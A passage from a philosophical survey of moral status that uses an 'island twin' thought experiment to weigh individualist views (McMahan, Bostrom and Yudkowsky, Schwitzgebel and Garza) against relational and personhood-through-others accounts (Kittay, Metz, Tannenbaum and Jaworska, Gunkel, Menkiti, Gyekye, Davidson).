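Most people find the appeal to species attractive because it raises the status of human beings who lack sophisticated capacities. McMahan tests it with a case in which it would lower someone's status. He supposes that the doctrine of original sin is true, but that God left the sin out of one woman, who grew up where nobody had heard of Jesus. If human beings in general deserve hell because they are sinful by nature, the appeal to species implies that she deserves it too. McMahan suspects that most people would expect a just God to consider whether she herself is sinful.

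Grau (2015), in *McMahan on Speciesism and Deprivation*, defends species comparisons for judging misfortune, which he separates from moral status. In *The Ethics of Killing*, McMahan also used Superchimps to argue about misfortune. He thought it absurd that ordinary chimpanzees would become unfortunate just because cleverer ones had raised the average. Grau doesn't find this absurd. If human beings became far more intelligent, a child born with today's normal intelligence might well be suffering a tragic deprivation. That seems right, but the argument is much less convincing for moral status. A man of average height becomes short if much taller people move into his village, and he may suffer for it, but hurting him doesn't become more or less wrong.

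The Superchimp case is a good argument against letting a being's moral status vary with the average abilities of its fellows, but a weaker one against views on which actual relationships matter, because the chimpanzee in the remote forest has no relationship with any Superchimp.

### Origins and relevant differences

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), propose two principles that fit the individualist view. Both concern beings with the same functionality and the same conscious experience. The principle of substrate non-discrimination is that two such beings have the same moral status if they differ only in what they are made of. The principle of ontogeny non-discrimination is that the same holds if they differ only in how they came into existence. Bostrom and Yudkowsky support the ontogeny principle by pointing out that people today mostly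 reject the idea that bloodline or caste affects moral status, and that even opponents of human cloning generally accept that a cloned baby would matter as much as any other baby.

Both twins are flesh and blood, so the substrate principle would matter only if there were a third copy with, say, silicon neurons and the same experiences. The ontogeny principle seems to settle the original case, since under it the chemical accident is irrelevant.

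The principle applies only to beings that differ in nothing but their origins, and the town twin also has a living mother and friends. To make it apply, we would have to move her to an empty island of her own after everyone who knew her had died. We would also have to count thirty years of upbringing as part of how the adult came into existence, which is broader than the usual meaning of the phrase. Because the principle excludes only origins and doesn't cover present relations, someone who thinks a person's living family adds to her moral status can accept it without contradiction.

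In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza allow relations an even larger role in moral status. They call their main argument the No-Relevant-Difference Argument.

1. If one being deserves some degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them that explains this.
2. There could be artificial minds that do not differ from human beings in any relevant respect.
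3. So there could be artificial minds that deserve a degree of moral consideration similar to that of human beings.

A relational theorist can accept the first premise as easily as an individualist can. Delon likewise says that a moral difference between two beings requires some other difference between them, but not necessarily an intrinsic one. Whether the second premise is true depends on which differences are relevant. Schwitzgebel and Garza propose what they call a psycho-social view of moral status, on which only psychological and social properties matter directly, and a being's body and materials matter only through their effects on those properties.

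Social properties therefore count in their own right on this view, and two beings with the same psychology could differ in status. This doesn't damage the argument, because its conclusion is only that *some* possible artificial minds deserve humanlike consideration, and these could be minds with friends and jobs. But the argument can't establish that the twins are equal. Anyone who ranks the island twin lower has to name a relevant difference, and "nobody has ever known her" is the right type of answer. The button case suggests that it isn't a good answer, though, since the stranger's pain counted before we knew whether he had any friends.

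### Infants and people with severe cognitive impairments

Individualism has much more trouble with people whose minds are less developed than the twins'. Most people believe that infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status and that most animals don't. But a newborn baby can't set ends by reasoning or think of herself as having a future, and some people never gain these abilities. Any capacity demanding enough to exclude dogs seems to exclude these human beings too, while sentience includes both. McMahan uses the name "separation problem" for the task of finding a morally significant intrinsic difference between all human beings and all other animals, and he believes it has no solution.

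Many philosophers appeal to potential. A baby will normally learn to reason and a puppy won't, so perhaps the capacity to *develop* a sophisticated mind is enough. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the army now. Defenders can answer that potential sometimes matters in the present. For example, adults wrong a child if they neglect to educate her for voting, although she can't vote yet. McMahan thinks this answer fails for killing. Neglecting a child's education harms the adult she will become, but if she is killed, there will be no such adult. He asks why respect for a nature she will have only if she lives should determine how wrong it is to kill her now.

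The appeal to potential has other problems. It seems to give even an early fetus full moral status, which many who make the appeal will not want, and it doesn't help include people whose impairments are permanent. Liao (2010), in *The basis of human moral status*, tries to include everyone by appealing to a different intrinsic property, the genetic basis for moral agency, which Liao distinguishes from potential. McMahan doubts that an appeal to genes can include everyone. If something blocked the genes that direct brain growth, the person had the potential for reason at first but probably lost it once the brain had grown abnormally, since the genes can't rebuild the brain. If the genes were defective, the person seems never to have been developing toward reason.

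Lowering the standard to sentience or other rudimentary capacities includes nearly all the human beings whom the more demanding accounts exclude, though not babies born without the higher brain, who can't be conscious. But it also gives most animals the same moral status as people, a result Tom Regan welcomed. Others try to make it more acceptable by pointing out that equal status doesn't require equal treatment, because an adult who can foresee and plan her future loses more by dying than a bird does. However, this comparison doesn't distinguish a dog from a baby with a fatal disease who will die before she can plan anything. It also makes the wrongness of killing depend on how much the victim loses, which contradicts the equal wrongness thesis.

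Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum look for an answer in what babies and impaired people can do with the help of those who raise them. McMahan instead gives up part of the common belief. His rough guide, which Delon quotes from *The Ethics of Killing*, is to treat animals no worse than we think morally sensitive Martians should treat human beings with comparable capacities. His position is consistent, but many people will be less confident of every premise in the argument for individualism than they are that a severely impaired child matters more than a dog. They have a reason to look for another ground of status, but not to rank the island twin lower, since she has all the capacities the child lacks.

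People who once could reason and have permanently lost the ability raise a different problem. McMahan considers two ways to include them and prefers the view that moral status can survive the loss of the capacities needed to acquire it, partly because this would also explain how we can wrong the dead. Suppose the town twin had fallen into an irreversible coma before the chemical accident, and the accident had copied her in that condition. On McMahan's preferred view, she would keep the status she acquired as a reasoning adult, but her copy would lack that status because it never reasoned, even though the two are identical molecule for molecule. An individualist has to accept that a being's past can make this difference, or else say that the original lost her status when she lost the ability to reason.

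## The view that moral status depends on relations with others

Many people would explain why a severely impaired child matters more than a dog by saying that he is somebody's son. Relational theories of moral status try to generalize this kind of explanation. Some philosophers think status comes from the relationships a being actually has. Others think it comes from the capacity for certain relationships, which a being can have even while it is alone. Still others think it comes from recognition, so that a being matters because people treat it as mattering. All these views are called "relational", but they have very different consequences for a mind that nobody has ever met.

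A relational theorist can agree that a being with moral status matters for its own sake. Thaddeus Metz, who defends a capacity account in a chapter of Tosam and Masitera's *African Agrarian Philosophy* (2023), points out that being valuable for its own sake is different from being valuable because of intrinsic properties. For example, rarity can make a thing more valuable for its own sake, and rarity depends on how many others like it exist.

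Individualists can accept that some duties are relational. In *Relational nonhuman personhood*, Delon distinguishes the form of a duty from its basis. A duty is relational in form if one person owes it to another and would wrong her by neglecting it. The sailor owes it to the island twin not to steal her water, but he could owe her this because of something about her alone. A duty conflicts with individualism only if its basis is relational.

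Most relational theories usually also give full status to anyone with a sophisticated mind, so the island twin is a poor test of them. A newborn is a better test. Suppose the chemical accident had produced a molecule-for-molecule copy of a healthy newborn girl who is in the town's maternity ward. The copy lies on the beach, hungry and crying. She has no parents, and nobody knows she exists. Does she matter as much as the girl in the ward?

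### Being someone's child

Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child, a relation that is partly biological and partly social, is sufficient for full moral status. The severely impaired child meets this condition whatever his abilities. The island baby doesn't meet it, because no woman gave birth to her and nobody is bringing her up. She also lacks the sophisticated mind that could give her full status on other grounds.

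Suppose the sailor hears her, wades ashore and adopts her. She is now someone's child, so on Kittay's account she has full moral status. But he waded ashore because she was crying, and she was still nobody's child then. If only the adoption gave her full status, he had a weaker reason to pick her up than to pick up someone's baby who had fallen off a ferry, which is hard to believe.

Kittay could reply that every human being so far has had a mother, so even a foundling is someone's child, whether or not anybody knows whose. This protects the account from actual counterexamples, but only by relying on biological descent. A foundling whose mother died in childbirth may have no social tie to any parent, and it's unclear why descent alone should matter morally when belonging to a species doesn't seem to.

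Bonnie Steinbock's view handles the case better. She holds that being someone's child only raises a status that a conscious being already has, so the island baby has some claim to the sailor's help, though a weaker one than the girl in the ward. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that neither Kittay nor Steinbock makes clear whether a family relationship gives reasons to people outside the family. If it doesn't, McMahan's argument that status must bind every moral agent applies to both views. Häyry (2016), in *Discoursive Humanity as a Transcendental Basis for Cognitive (Dis)Ability Ethics and Policies*, compares Kittay's theory with McMahan's and concludes that neither alone adequately supports its author's claims about infants with severe cognitive disabilities.

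### Belonging to a society

Mary Anne Warren considers membership of a community, not just a family, and this membership can have both biological and social requirements. These requirements are difficult to get right. A purely social test might include a family dog, because it takes part in family life, and exclude a hermit. A purely biological test includes babies born without the higher brain. Requiring both excludes the dog, but it also excludes a baby on an island who is human but belongs to no community.

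Relationships can also be stronger or weaker. A girl whose parents and grandparents dote on her has stronger family relationships than a girl whose parents never visit her. Anyone who bases moral status on relationships has to explain why the first girl doesn't matter more.

Elizabeth Anderson's account combines a capacity with membership in human society. A being can have rights only if it is capable of reciprocal accommodation with moral agents, which means roughly that they can adjust to each other. A rat may be capable of this with an owner who loves rats but not with most people, so it could have a right against its owner that it doesn't have against the neighbors. If a being has this capacity and belongs to human society, whether or not it is human, it has rights to non-interference and help from human beings, though perhaps weaker ones than those that come with full moral status. The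 island baby has the capacity, since anyone who picked her up could learn to soothe her and she could learn to settle. But she doesn't yet belong to human society, so Anderson's account doesn't establish that she has rights.

Anderson also suggests that human beings have an interest in being dignified in the eyes of the human community. Leaving a severely impaired man naked in a corridor degrades him, but leaving a dog without clothes does not degrade it. This interest may explain why a man and a dog with similar minds need different treatment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it does not explain why killing the man would be so much worse than killing the dog.

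On Margaret Gilbert's joint-commitment view, even the adult twin may lack the rights of full moral status. If only the people who made the commitment have these rights, she lacks them, although she can reason as well as anyone in town. If people can also grant the rights to others who took no part, she may have them, but then people could also grant them to every animal.

### The capacity to commune

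Metz avoids these results by asking which relationships a being *could* have. He draws on three ideas from African philosophy: human dignity, the importance of community and a great chain of being. The traditional chain ranks minerals, plants, animals, human beings and ancestors by the strength of a life force that runs through all of them. Metz leaves out the life force and ranks beings by their capacity for communal relationships.

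A communal relationship in his sense combines identity and solidarity. People identify with each other when they feel they belong together and voluntarily cooperate to support each other's goals. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for each other's sake. A being can take part in such a relationship as a subject, by relating to others in these ways, or as an object, when others relate to it in these ways.

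In Metz's view, nearly all human persons can be both subjects and objects, so they have full moral status. Dogs, cows and mice can be objects but not subjects, so they have partial status. Rocks, shrubs and mosquitoes can be neither, so they have none. When urgent interests conflict, those of a being with full status come first, but nobody may sacrifice an animal's urgent interests for a person's trivial ones. Metz therefore thinks it is right to shoot a pig if someone needs it for food, but wrong to shoot one for sport.

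The sailor could look after the island baby, so she has moral status before he hears her, and as much of it as the girl in the ward. The adult twin could cooperate with him and care about him, so she has full status too. Metz applies the same reasoning to wild animals that nobody has befriended, which matter because people could commune with them.

He makes an exception for beings that are completely out of reach. He imagines intelligent, sentient beings in another galaxy whom we can't affect in any way. He thinks they may have dignity but have no moral status in relation to us, because we could do nothing for them or to them. If the island twin had formed in that galaxy, she would have the same intrinsic properties but no moral status in relation to us.

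This makes no difference to what anyone should do, although it seems to contradict individualism. An individualist would say that the distant twin has full moral status and that our duties to her never come up. If somebody invented a weapon that could reach her, Metz would have to say that she had just acquired a status in relation to us. An individualist would say that she had full moral status all along, but both would forbid firing the weapon.

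Motsamai Molefe objects that if humans died out and Martians remained on Earth, the Martians would still have duties to each other and to goats and pigeons. Metz accepts the point and limits his account to the duties of human agents. His theoretical reason is that moral words get part of their meaning from the behavior a community of speakers has applied them to, so we can't know what "wrong" would refer to for Martians. McMahan would not regard Metz's account as a theory of moral status, because he thinks a being's moral status must give Martians duties too.

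In Metz's account, whether a being has moral status for human agents depends mostly on the design of its mind. He says that, roughly speaking, a being has moral status if it has intentional states (states directed at something, such as wanting food) and a quality of life, and if we can affect it. The first two conditions concern the being's own mind. The third is true of every being that anyone could help or harm, so no one can use it to justify ignoring a creature whose fate depends on them. An individualist who bases moral status on sentience would include nearly the same beings.

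Relations matter more to *how much* status a being has. Metz ranks human beings who can't be subjects of communal relationships above animals with similar minds, because typical human beings are more able to commune with these human beings. As evidence, he mentions that people do so more often and more intensely, and that these human beings are more like us biologically, psychologically and socially. Molefe replies that doing more for someone doesn't show that she has a higher status, since parents do more for their own children. Metz answers that he is comparing what people in general can do for different kinds of beings. He also denies that his ranking is prejudice in favor of our species, because a nonhuman being that resembled us as closely would have the same status.

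But how well people can commune with a mouse depends partly on what people are like, so Metz's account makes moral status depend on the design of both parties. If human beings gradually lost the ability to feel anything for mice, every mouse would seem to lose status without having changed, much as McMahan's forest chimpanzee would gain status from the success of the Superchimps.

### Learning by doing

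Tannenbaum and Jaworska (2014) argue that a baby has a higher moral status than a dog with similar cognitive abilities because the baby, unlike the dog, can take part in a person-rearing relationship. In such a relationship, someone brings up a child with the aim that she will acquire sophisticated capacities such as reasoning.

In their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the two philosophers compare the baby with someone learning the piano. The learner slowly reads a few notes and presses some of the keys because he wants to master the instrument. They think that, in the right conditions, he is incompletely realizing piano playing rather than playing badly, and that his goal connects what he is doing to the finished skill. A cat walking across the keyboard might press the same keys, but it wouldn't be learning to play.

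On Tannenbaum and Jaworska's view, a baby doesn't have the goal of becoming a reasoner, so her carer has it for her. When her father smiles, waits for her to smile back and smiles again, he is guided by the aim that she will eventually think for herself. Because of this aim, her part in the game counts as following a rule, which incompletely realizes practical reasoning. They argue that if practical reasoning gives adults a high moral status, the capacity to realize it incompletely should raise the baby's status too.

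Two background conditions keep people from raising a creature's status just by having high hopes for it. It must be reasonable for the carer to adopt the aim, and the learner's activities must be a feasible way to achieve it. A healthy baby meets both conditions, since adults can reasonably expect her to learn to think and simple games help her do so. A dog can flourish completely without sophisticated thought, so its owner usually has no good reason to adopt this aim. Even if unusual circumstances gave the owner a reason, nothing the dog does would lead to sophisticated thought.

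Tannenbaum and Jaworska extend the account to many people who will never acquire sophisticated capacities. A carer has to want the person in her care to flourish, and they hold that human flourishing includes developing these capacities. If the person can't develop them, she can't reasonably aim for that, but she can use it as a standard for choosing the next best aim, such as teaching him to take turns. His activities can be a feasible means to that lesser aim, so he has the raised status too.

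The island baby has nobody to smile at her, but her status comes from having a capacity, whether or not she exercises it. She can play the smiling game in the same sense in which the island twin can play squash. Tannenbaum and Jaworska regard basing status on a capacity as an advantage, because a capacity that belongs to the baby herself can give reasons to everyone, not only to her parents. The person-rearing relationship also doesn't have to exist for her to have this status. The account describes her capacity by mentioning other people, but whether she has it depends on what she is like and on a standard for what would count as her flourishing. Tannenbaum and Jaworska claim to have shown only that this capacity gives her a higher status than the dog's, not that it gives her *full* moral status.

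### Anomaly, Hadit and Briefly

Tannenbaum and Jaworska leave open whether the standard of flourishing comes from what is good for normal members of a being's species or from the highest capacities that the being's own genes have ever given it the potential to develop. In *The Problem with Person-Rearing Accounts of Moral Status*, Timmerman and Fischer (2019) argue that each option has unacceptable consequences.

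The first case is Anomaly, a girl with human parents and a random mutation so large that she genetically belongs to a new species. She looks like any other girl, but her mind will never develop beyond that of an average two-year-old. Another girl has human genes and the same mental limits. By the species standard, the human girl would flourish more if she could reason, but Anomaly wouldn't, because she is the only member of her species and reasoning isn't normal for it. Anomaly's parents therefore can't reasonably use reasoning as a standard for raising her, so on this view she has a lower moral status than the human girl.

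Tannenbaum and Jaworska could say that Anomaly's parents ought to raise her as a person anyway. Timmerman and Fischer reply that this lets outside reasons determine what is reasonable. If a beloved but delusional relative's dying wish was that you raise a dog as a person, you might have such a reason, and on this view the dog's moral status would rise. The feasibility condition might not exclude the dog, even though the dog would never learn to reason. For severely impaired people, the condition requires only a feasible means to the next best aim, and a clever dog might meet that requirement.

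Changing the definition of a species doesn't help much. If species depends on appearance, Anomaly counts as human, but then looking human matters morally. If it depends on descent, a puppy born to a woman would count as human too.

The alternative standard, genetic potential, avoids the problem of species but distinguishes between two babies with the same disability, whom Timmerman and Fischer call Hadit and Neverdid. Hadit's genes gave her the potential for sophisticated thought, but something went wrong as she developed. Neverdid never had that potential because of a genetic defect. By this standard, Hadit's parents can reasonably raise her as a person and Neverdid's parents can't, so Hadit matters more. Tannenbaum and Jaworska accept that their account has this consequence if the genetic standard is correct. Timmerman and Fischer find the distinction arbitrary, especially since gene editing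 might one day correct Neverdid's defect. We don't say that a child born with cataracts never had the potential to see, because surgeons can remove the cataracts.

Even having once had the potential for sophisticated thought may not matter. Timmerman and Fischer imagine a scientist who edits a newborn puppy's genes so that, in the right environment, he would grow up to be a person. She soon changes her mind and reverses the edits, and the puppy, Briefly, grows into an ordinary dog. He once had that potential, as Hadit did, but it seems absurd that having it for so short a time should permanently raise his status. Someone who thinks past potential matters could reply that Hadit's was natural and Briefly's came from a laboratory. But then status would depend on where a capacity came from, which doesn't affect what either of them can now learn from a carer.

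Tannenbaum and Jaworska had already replied to David DeGrazia and other critics, denying that possible enhancements of dogs give their account implausible consequences. They could also accept that Briefly has the same status as Hadit, but Timmerman and Fischer think this would commit them to much more. Because the technique works on any dog, its mere existence might give every dog the relevant potential, even if the inventor locked it in a vault and never used it.

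The objections show how much of the account depends on species and genes, which individualists and their opponents were already arguing about. Anomaly and Briefly could each have the same social life as the beings they are compared with. But the objections don't refute the idea that a baby's capacity to learn from others is morally important.

### Deciding first and finding the properties afterwards

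Capacity theorists and individualists both begin by asking what a being is like. In *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025) think this is the wrong place to start. They describe this usual approach as an argument.

1. A certain property is sufficient for a certain moral status.
2. This being has the property.
3. So this being has that moral status.

Proponents of the relational view doubt that anyone can establish which properties matter or be sure which beings have them. They also claim that people decide who counts while dealing with others, and find properties to justify the decision afterwards. For example, a family that names a piglet and lets it sleep in the kitchen may soon be telling visitors how clever it is, without mentioning that the pigs in the shed are just as clever.

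Gunkel bases his version on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that we face a moral demand when we encounter another, before we know what the other is. Coeckelbergh pays more attention to language and technology, which shape how a creature appears to us before we think about its status. On a factory farm, for example, pigs appear as raw material. He also thinks people help create moral status by declaring it, somewhat as a registrar creates a marriage by pronouncing two people married.

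Vincent Müller and others object that without fixed criteria the approach leads to relativism. Coeckelbergh replies that moral status becomes a social fact, which no individual can change by thinking differently, and that only some claims about status make sense within a given linguistic community. This answers the worry that any claim about status would be acceptable, but it does little for people whom a whole society excludes, because their exclusion can be a stable social fact too, as it was when severely impaired people lived in institutions.

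Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the relational approach is a disguised appeal to properties, because how we relate to others depends on what those others are like. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties do have a role, but only as they appear to us in a social setting. They say we never have access to what a thing is in itself, so defenders of properties may be relying on relations without acknowledging it.

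Sven Nyholm's objection is harder to answer. He thinks Gunkel is probably right that people don't usually identify a being's properties first and then work out how to treat it, but he denies that this makes the properties unimportant to how we *should* treat it. How people come to believe that a pig matters is a separate question from what makes it matter. The piglet was clever before the family took it in, although they only noticed afterwards.

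### Minds that nobody notices

*On the moral status of AI entities and robots* (2026) lists five objections to the social-relational approach, including that it makes status depend on human recognition and that it excludes artificial minds that aren't social. If a toy robot greets its owner every morning, he may come to treat it as one of the family even if it feels nothing. A machine that could suffer but never spoke to anyone might get no consideration. Gunkel would answer the second of these objections by saying that an artificial mind's standing depends on its role in society, and that a machine can have a role without being sociable. A machine that runs a warehouse has one, for example. But this answer doesn't help a mind that nobody has noticed, because it has no role in society.

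This approach may still give the island baby moral status. If status is a social fact, it can cover people whom nobody has met, just as a law can protect babies who will be born tomorrow. The people in town already treat human babies as mattering, whether or not they have met them. So Coeckelbergh could say that the island baby has the same status as the girl in the ward. But her status would depend on the town's practice, and she might not have it if the people there left unwanted infants to die.

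Gunkel and Coeckelbergh criticize the ways people avoid noticing others. They say that language, technology and the absence of social relations "deface" animals, so that we see them as things, and they ask us to re-examine the conditions that exclude animals. This is good advice, but if moral status begins with recognition, it is hard to explain how hens in a windowless shed are wronged. Either the hens had a claim on us before anyone noticed them, in which case recognition didn't create it, or they had no claim and ignoring them wronged no one.

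Existing practice also gives the least guidance about unfamiliar minds, which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh particularly want to make room for. Suppose a ship's captain is about to dump fuel on a reef that nobody has explored. He hasn't met anything that lives there, so no encounter has given him an obligation, and his society has no settled way of treating such creatures. He should still ask whether anything there could suffer.

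## The view that a mind becomes a person only among other persons

When the captain asks what lives on the reef, he assumes that minds could be there whether or not anyone has met them. Some philosophers reject this assumption for sophisticated minds. They hold that a creature that had always been alone could not be a person, and a few hold that it could not even think. If they are right, the sailor is comparing a person in the town with something on the island that only looks like a person, rather than two people with different amounts of company.

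In philosophy, "person" usually means a being, human or not, that has a sense of itself and of its past and future, and can make choices and answer for them. Many writers also use the word for a being with the moral status that they think goes with these capacities, and some add the condition that other people treat the being as a person. *Sorting Out Aspects of Personhood* (Laitinen 2007) separates the capacities, the status and the treatment, which is useful because a mind might need other persons for one of them and not for the others.

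### Fichte's summons and Hegel's struggle

In 1796 Johann Gottlieb Fichte argued that nobody can discover her own freedom by herself. He thought another person has to "summon" her by saying or doing something that she understands as a free act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recognition* summarizes the argument.

1. To be conscious of myself as free, I have to understand my actions as coming from a free will.
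2. I can understand my own actions in this way only by understanding somebody else's actions in this way.
3. So I can't become conscious of myself as free unless somebody else acts towards me in a way that I understand as free.

A father who wants his spoon back can pull it out of his daughter's hand, or hold out his own hand and wait. If he waits, she may notice for the first time that she can choose whether to give it back.

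The second premise isn't obvious, since a child alone in front of two puddles might notice that she could jump in either. If it is true, she must understand something as a free person's act, but she could do that by mistake. The island twin seems to remember her father's outstretched hand, and a false memory can give her the idea of freedom just as a true one can. The dependence on other people is therefore only causal, and someone who has learned that she is free won't forget it if a shipwreck leaves her alone. Ikäheimo, in *Recognition and the Human Life-Form* (2022), also reads the summons as something human beings need in order to *develop* into free rational beings, though he thinks Fichte never adequately separated personhood, recognition and freedom.

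G. W. F. Hegel recast the summons as a fight. In his early version, someone attacks your property mainly to remind you that she has moral standing too, which you ignored when you took possession. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), each fighter risks death to prove that this standing matters more to her than staying alive. The fight can't give either of them the recognition she wants, because the loser either dies or surrenders and becomes a slave, whose judgment the master doesn't respect. Hegel concluded that recognition has to be mutual, and that it takes institutions, such as an order of rights, to secure it.

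This is a good argument about what kind of recognition is worth having, but it doesn't settle whether being a person *consists* in having it. Robert Brandom, who has revived Hegel's idea, describes self-consciousness as essentially a social achievement. He says that to recognize someone is to take her to be capable of undertaking responsibilities and exercising authority. Some authority clearly exists only because others grant it. A club treasurer can spend the club's money because the members treat her signature as binding, and she would lose that authority if they all died.

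Personhood doesn't seem to work like this. If the town twin were the last human alive, she could still regret an unanswered letter, decide to plant beans and blame herself for letting them die. A follower of Brandom could say that earlier recognition gave her these abilities and that she now maintains them alone. That is plausible, but then the recognition is in her past, and perhaps only its lasting effects on her matter.

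Laitinen raises a moral objection to some views of this kind, similar to the one about the hens in the windowless shed. If nobody is a person without recognition, as Daniel Dennett holds, and only persons have the moral status of persons, then racists could escape criticism by consistently refusing to recognize their victims. Laitinen therefore argues that a being's capacities give it moral status, and that recognition is other people's more or less adequate response to that status. He still thinks that recognition is part of being a fully actual person, much as a building may have to match an architect's whole plan to count as finished. The island twin would then have a full claim to decent treatment even though it was not a fully actual person.

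Laitinen notes that we might need other people to develop the capacities themselves, to sustain them or to exercise them. Only the first kind of dependence seems uncontroversial to him, since a castaway can sustain and exercise many of her capacities alone. Even the first is an empirical claim about what human beings need "in the lack of magic pills". The chemical accident that made the island twin was in effect a magic pill, so she is not a counterexample to what Laitinen says about ordinary children.

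### Second persons

The philosopher Annette Baier made childhood part of the definition of a person. The encyclopedia entry *Baier, Annette (1929–)* quotes her: "Persons essentially are second persons who grow up with other persons." In her view, we acquire the "arts of personhood" from the people who bring us up. We become conscious of ourselves when others address us and we address them, which means learning to use the word "you". A girl whose brother says "You broke it!" has to see herself as someone he can accuse, and when she answers "No, you did!" she treats him the same way.

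Baier also thought that an action counts as intentional only against a background of competences that depend on a culture. For example, moving a pen across paper counts as signing a contract only in a society that has contracts.

If growing up with others is part of what "person" means, the dependence is constitutive, and being a person is like being a war veteran. A veteran is still a veteran if he later lives alone, and the town twin would still be a person if she were later cut off from others. But no training can make someone a veteran if they never served. Similarly, no chemical accident could produce a second person, and the island twin would not be a person however well she could argue, apologize and keep her temper.

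Baier's claim that people learn the arts of personhood from other persons is very plausible as an account of how they acquire these skills, but then personhood depends on others only causally. A woman who had the skills without being taught could still use them, just as a woman who can swim won't drown merely because nobody taught her. Read as a definition, the claim is harder to refute, but it is then unclear why anyone should care whether she has the title of "person". The definition tells a sailor who meets her on a beach less, because she can still talk with him about what they owe each other.

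Farkas (2023), in *The Lives of Others*, defends the opposite view, which she takes from Descartes. She argues that if a demon deceived her about everything outside her mind, her experience could be exactly as it is now, so she could be the only being in the world and still have all her present mental states. She accepts that such experiences may in practice require a brain and even a body, but she denies that they consist even partly in relations to anything outside her.

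Acts like promising seem to be a problem for Farkas. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid said that a man can see, remember and judge without any other intelligent being, but can't ask a question or make a promise without one. Farkas answers that only part of promising is mental, the experience of seeming to make a promise, and that a solitary being could have that experience too. If the island twin solemnly promises half her fish to a log that she takes for a sleeping man, she may have promised nothing, but her state of mind is the same as if the man had been there.

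Farkas says that she can't hope to convert anyone who doesn't already find this picture appealing, and she doesn't argue in her paper that it is better than its rivals. The paper does show how much a defender of the solitary mind can concede. Promises, friendships and conversations depend constitutively on other people, and someone who has only ever seemed to have them has missed a great deal, but it doesn't follow that she isn't a person.

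### Menkiti and Gyekye on failing to become a person

*African communalism, persons, and the case of non-human animals* discusses a southern African saying that a person is a person through other persons. The philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave a strong version of this idea in 1984. He wrote that in the African view, someone is defined as a person by the community rather than by any fixed quality such as rationality or memory. On this view, being born human isn't enough. People achieve personhood by carrying out the obligations of their place in the community, and they can fail.

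Menkiti offered two pieces of evidence. The first was that speakers of English and many other languages often call a baby "it", which he took to mean that a baby isn't yet a person. The second was that African societies hold elaborate funerals for the old but show relatively little ritual grief for a dead child.

The Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, disputes Menkiti's arguments from pronouns and from funerals. Akan, a language of Ghana, uses one pronoun for men, women, babies and dogs, and the Ga-Dangme languages use one for all of these and for stones as well. By Menkiti's reasoning, then, a village's oldest man wouldn't be a person either. Gyekye also argues that funeral customs don't reflect whether the dead were persons. An old man who did little for others may get a plain funeral, and the Akan restrain their grief for a child partly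 because they believe that too much of it will make the mother infertile or keep the child from being reborn.

Gyekye admits that some Akan expressions seem to support Menkiti's view. People say of a cruel or selfish man that "he is not a person". But Gyekye thinks they say this because they expect better of him, since he has a capacity for virtue. Gyekye makes a similar point about a man who never marries, has no children and achieves nothing. The Akan may call him a useless person, but he is still a person and has only failed to attain social status.

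Babies don't have a working moral sense yet, but they will normally develop one, while a colt never will. The community trains this capacity but doesn't create it. Gyekye concludes that other people only partly constitute a person, because people can also step back from their community's values and reject some of them. They have dignity because they are persons, whether one explains it as Kant did or by the Akan maxim that everyone is a child of God. The disagreement matters because if dignity comes with personhood, and personhood comes with social success, then a man whose neighbors consider him a failure loses his basic worth too.

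Menkiti's defenders say he was not describing basic worth. Bernard Matolino reads him as claiming that the community makes persons exist, but Ikuenobe (2017), in *Matolino’s misunderstanding of Menkiti’s African moral view of the person and community*, takes "person" in his work to be a moral notion. *Moral force and the “it-it” in Menkiti’s normative conception of personhood* defends Menkiti's claim that babies and the forgotten dead, whom he calls "it", have some moral standing. On this reading, "person" is closer to a title for moral maturity than to a synonym for "moral patient". The island baby can have moral status without being a person in this sense, and so can the adult twin, who has never had an obligation to anyone in particular. Menkiti and Gyekye would then agree on more than they seem to, since both think people can fail at something their neighbors judge them on.

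It would still matter who judges personhood, and by what standard. Manzini (2018), in *Menkiti's normative communitarian conception of personhood as gendered, ableist and anti-queer*, argues for rejecting Menkiti's account because it marginalizes people. If the obligations include marrying and raising children, a gay man may fall short of them however kind he is, and so may a woman who is too disabled to do the work her village expects. The Blog of the APA's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Personhood* (2024), a review of Oritsegbubemi Oyowe's book about Menkiti, raises the question of whether socially conferred personhood would be like membership of a country club, which people want but the world might be better off without. The review contrasts clubs with money, which people also made up but which is useful. A title for moral maturity may also be useful, because it gives people something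 to live up to, but that is no reason to make protection from harm depend on it.

An elder who is shipwrecked late in life has already met Menkiti's conditions for personhood, so he presumably remains a person. After he dies, he may remain one only as long as people at home remember him, because Menkiti thought that the dead go back to being "it" once nobody remembers their names.

### Davidson's triangulation argument

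Davidson asks a more basic question, whether a solitary creature could think at all. Manninen, in *On the Impossibility of Solitary Persons*, quotes the main steps of his argument from "The Second Person" (1992). A child babbles, happens to make a sound like "table" near a table, and gets a reward. After many repetitions she says "table" whenever a table is there. Davidson finds three patterns of similarity in this. The child finds the tables similar, the adults find the tables similar, and the adults find the child's sounds similar. These patterns give three lines, from the child to the table, from the adults to the table, and from the adults to the child.

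This triangle is supposed to settle what the child's word is about. The sound she makes has a long chain of causes, including the carpenter who made the table, the table, the light coming off it and a pattern on her retina. If she were alone, nothing would single out the table as the cause her word is about. But the adults' responses have a chain of causes too, and it meets hers at the table, not on her retina.

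The triangle is also supposed to make error possible. Suppose she says "table" to a large crate at dusk. If she has always been alone, we could say that she made a mistake, or that her sound means "table, or crate at dusk" and she got it right. Nothing favors one description over the other. If adults who usually respond as she does don't respond to the crate, she can discover from the difference that she was wrong. Martin Montminy quotes Davidson's claim that thought depends on society both for the awareness that one might be wrong and for fixing what one is thinking about.

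Davidson thought triangulation was necessary for thought but not sufficient. He also thought it constitutes meaning and is not just a way to teach it. James's *Triangulating Triangulation* quotes a passage in which Davidson insisted that the interaction itself gives words their content, so triangulation isn't a matter of one person grasping a meaning that is already there.

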